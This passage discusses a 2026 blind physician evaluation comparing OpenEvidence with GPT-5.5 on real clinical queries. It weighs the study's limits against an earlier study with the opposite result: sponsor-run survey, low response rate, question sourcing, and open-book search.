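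Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, got the opposite result. They had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers without knowing which system had written them. The main set was 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 24.7 percentage points higher than its loss rate, while GPT-5.5's win rate was 21.1 points lower than its loss rate. OpenEvidence ran the survey, and only 1.2% of the physicians it contacted completed the evaluation.

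The real queries in the earlier study came from a hospital's version of ChatGPT, so each study favoured the kind of tool physicians had originally asked. The source of the questions can't be the whole explanation, because OpenEvidence also came first, by a smaller margin, on the questions Feng and colleagues took from HealthBench, a public benchmark. Physicians may also want different tools for different tasks. Adam Rodman, a physician Spichak interviewed, looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but uses a general model for difficult cases.

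The general models in Feng and colleagues' study could search the web, so both they and OpenEvidence were tested with the book open. The physicians judged whole products, including the search, the choice of sources and the style of the answers. To measure what the medical sources contribute, someone would have to run OpenEvidence's own model on the same questions without those sources.
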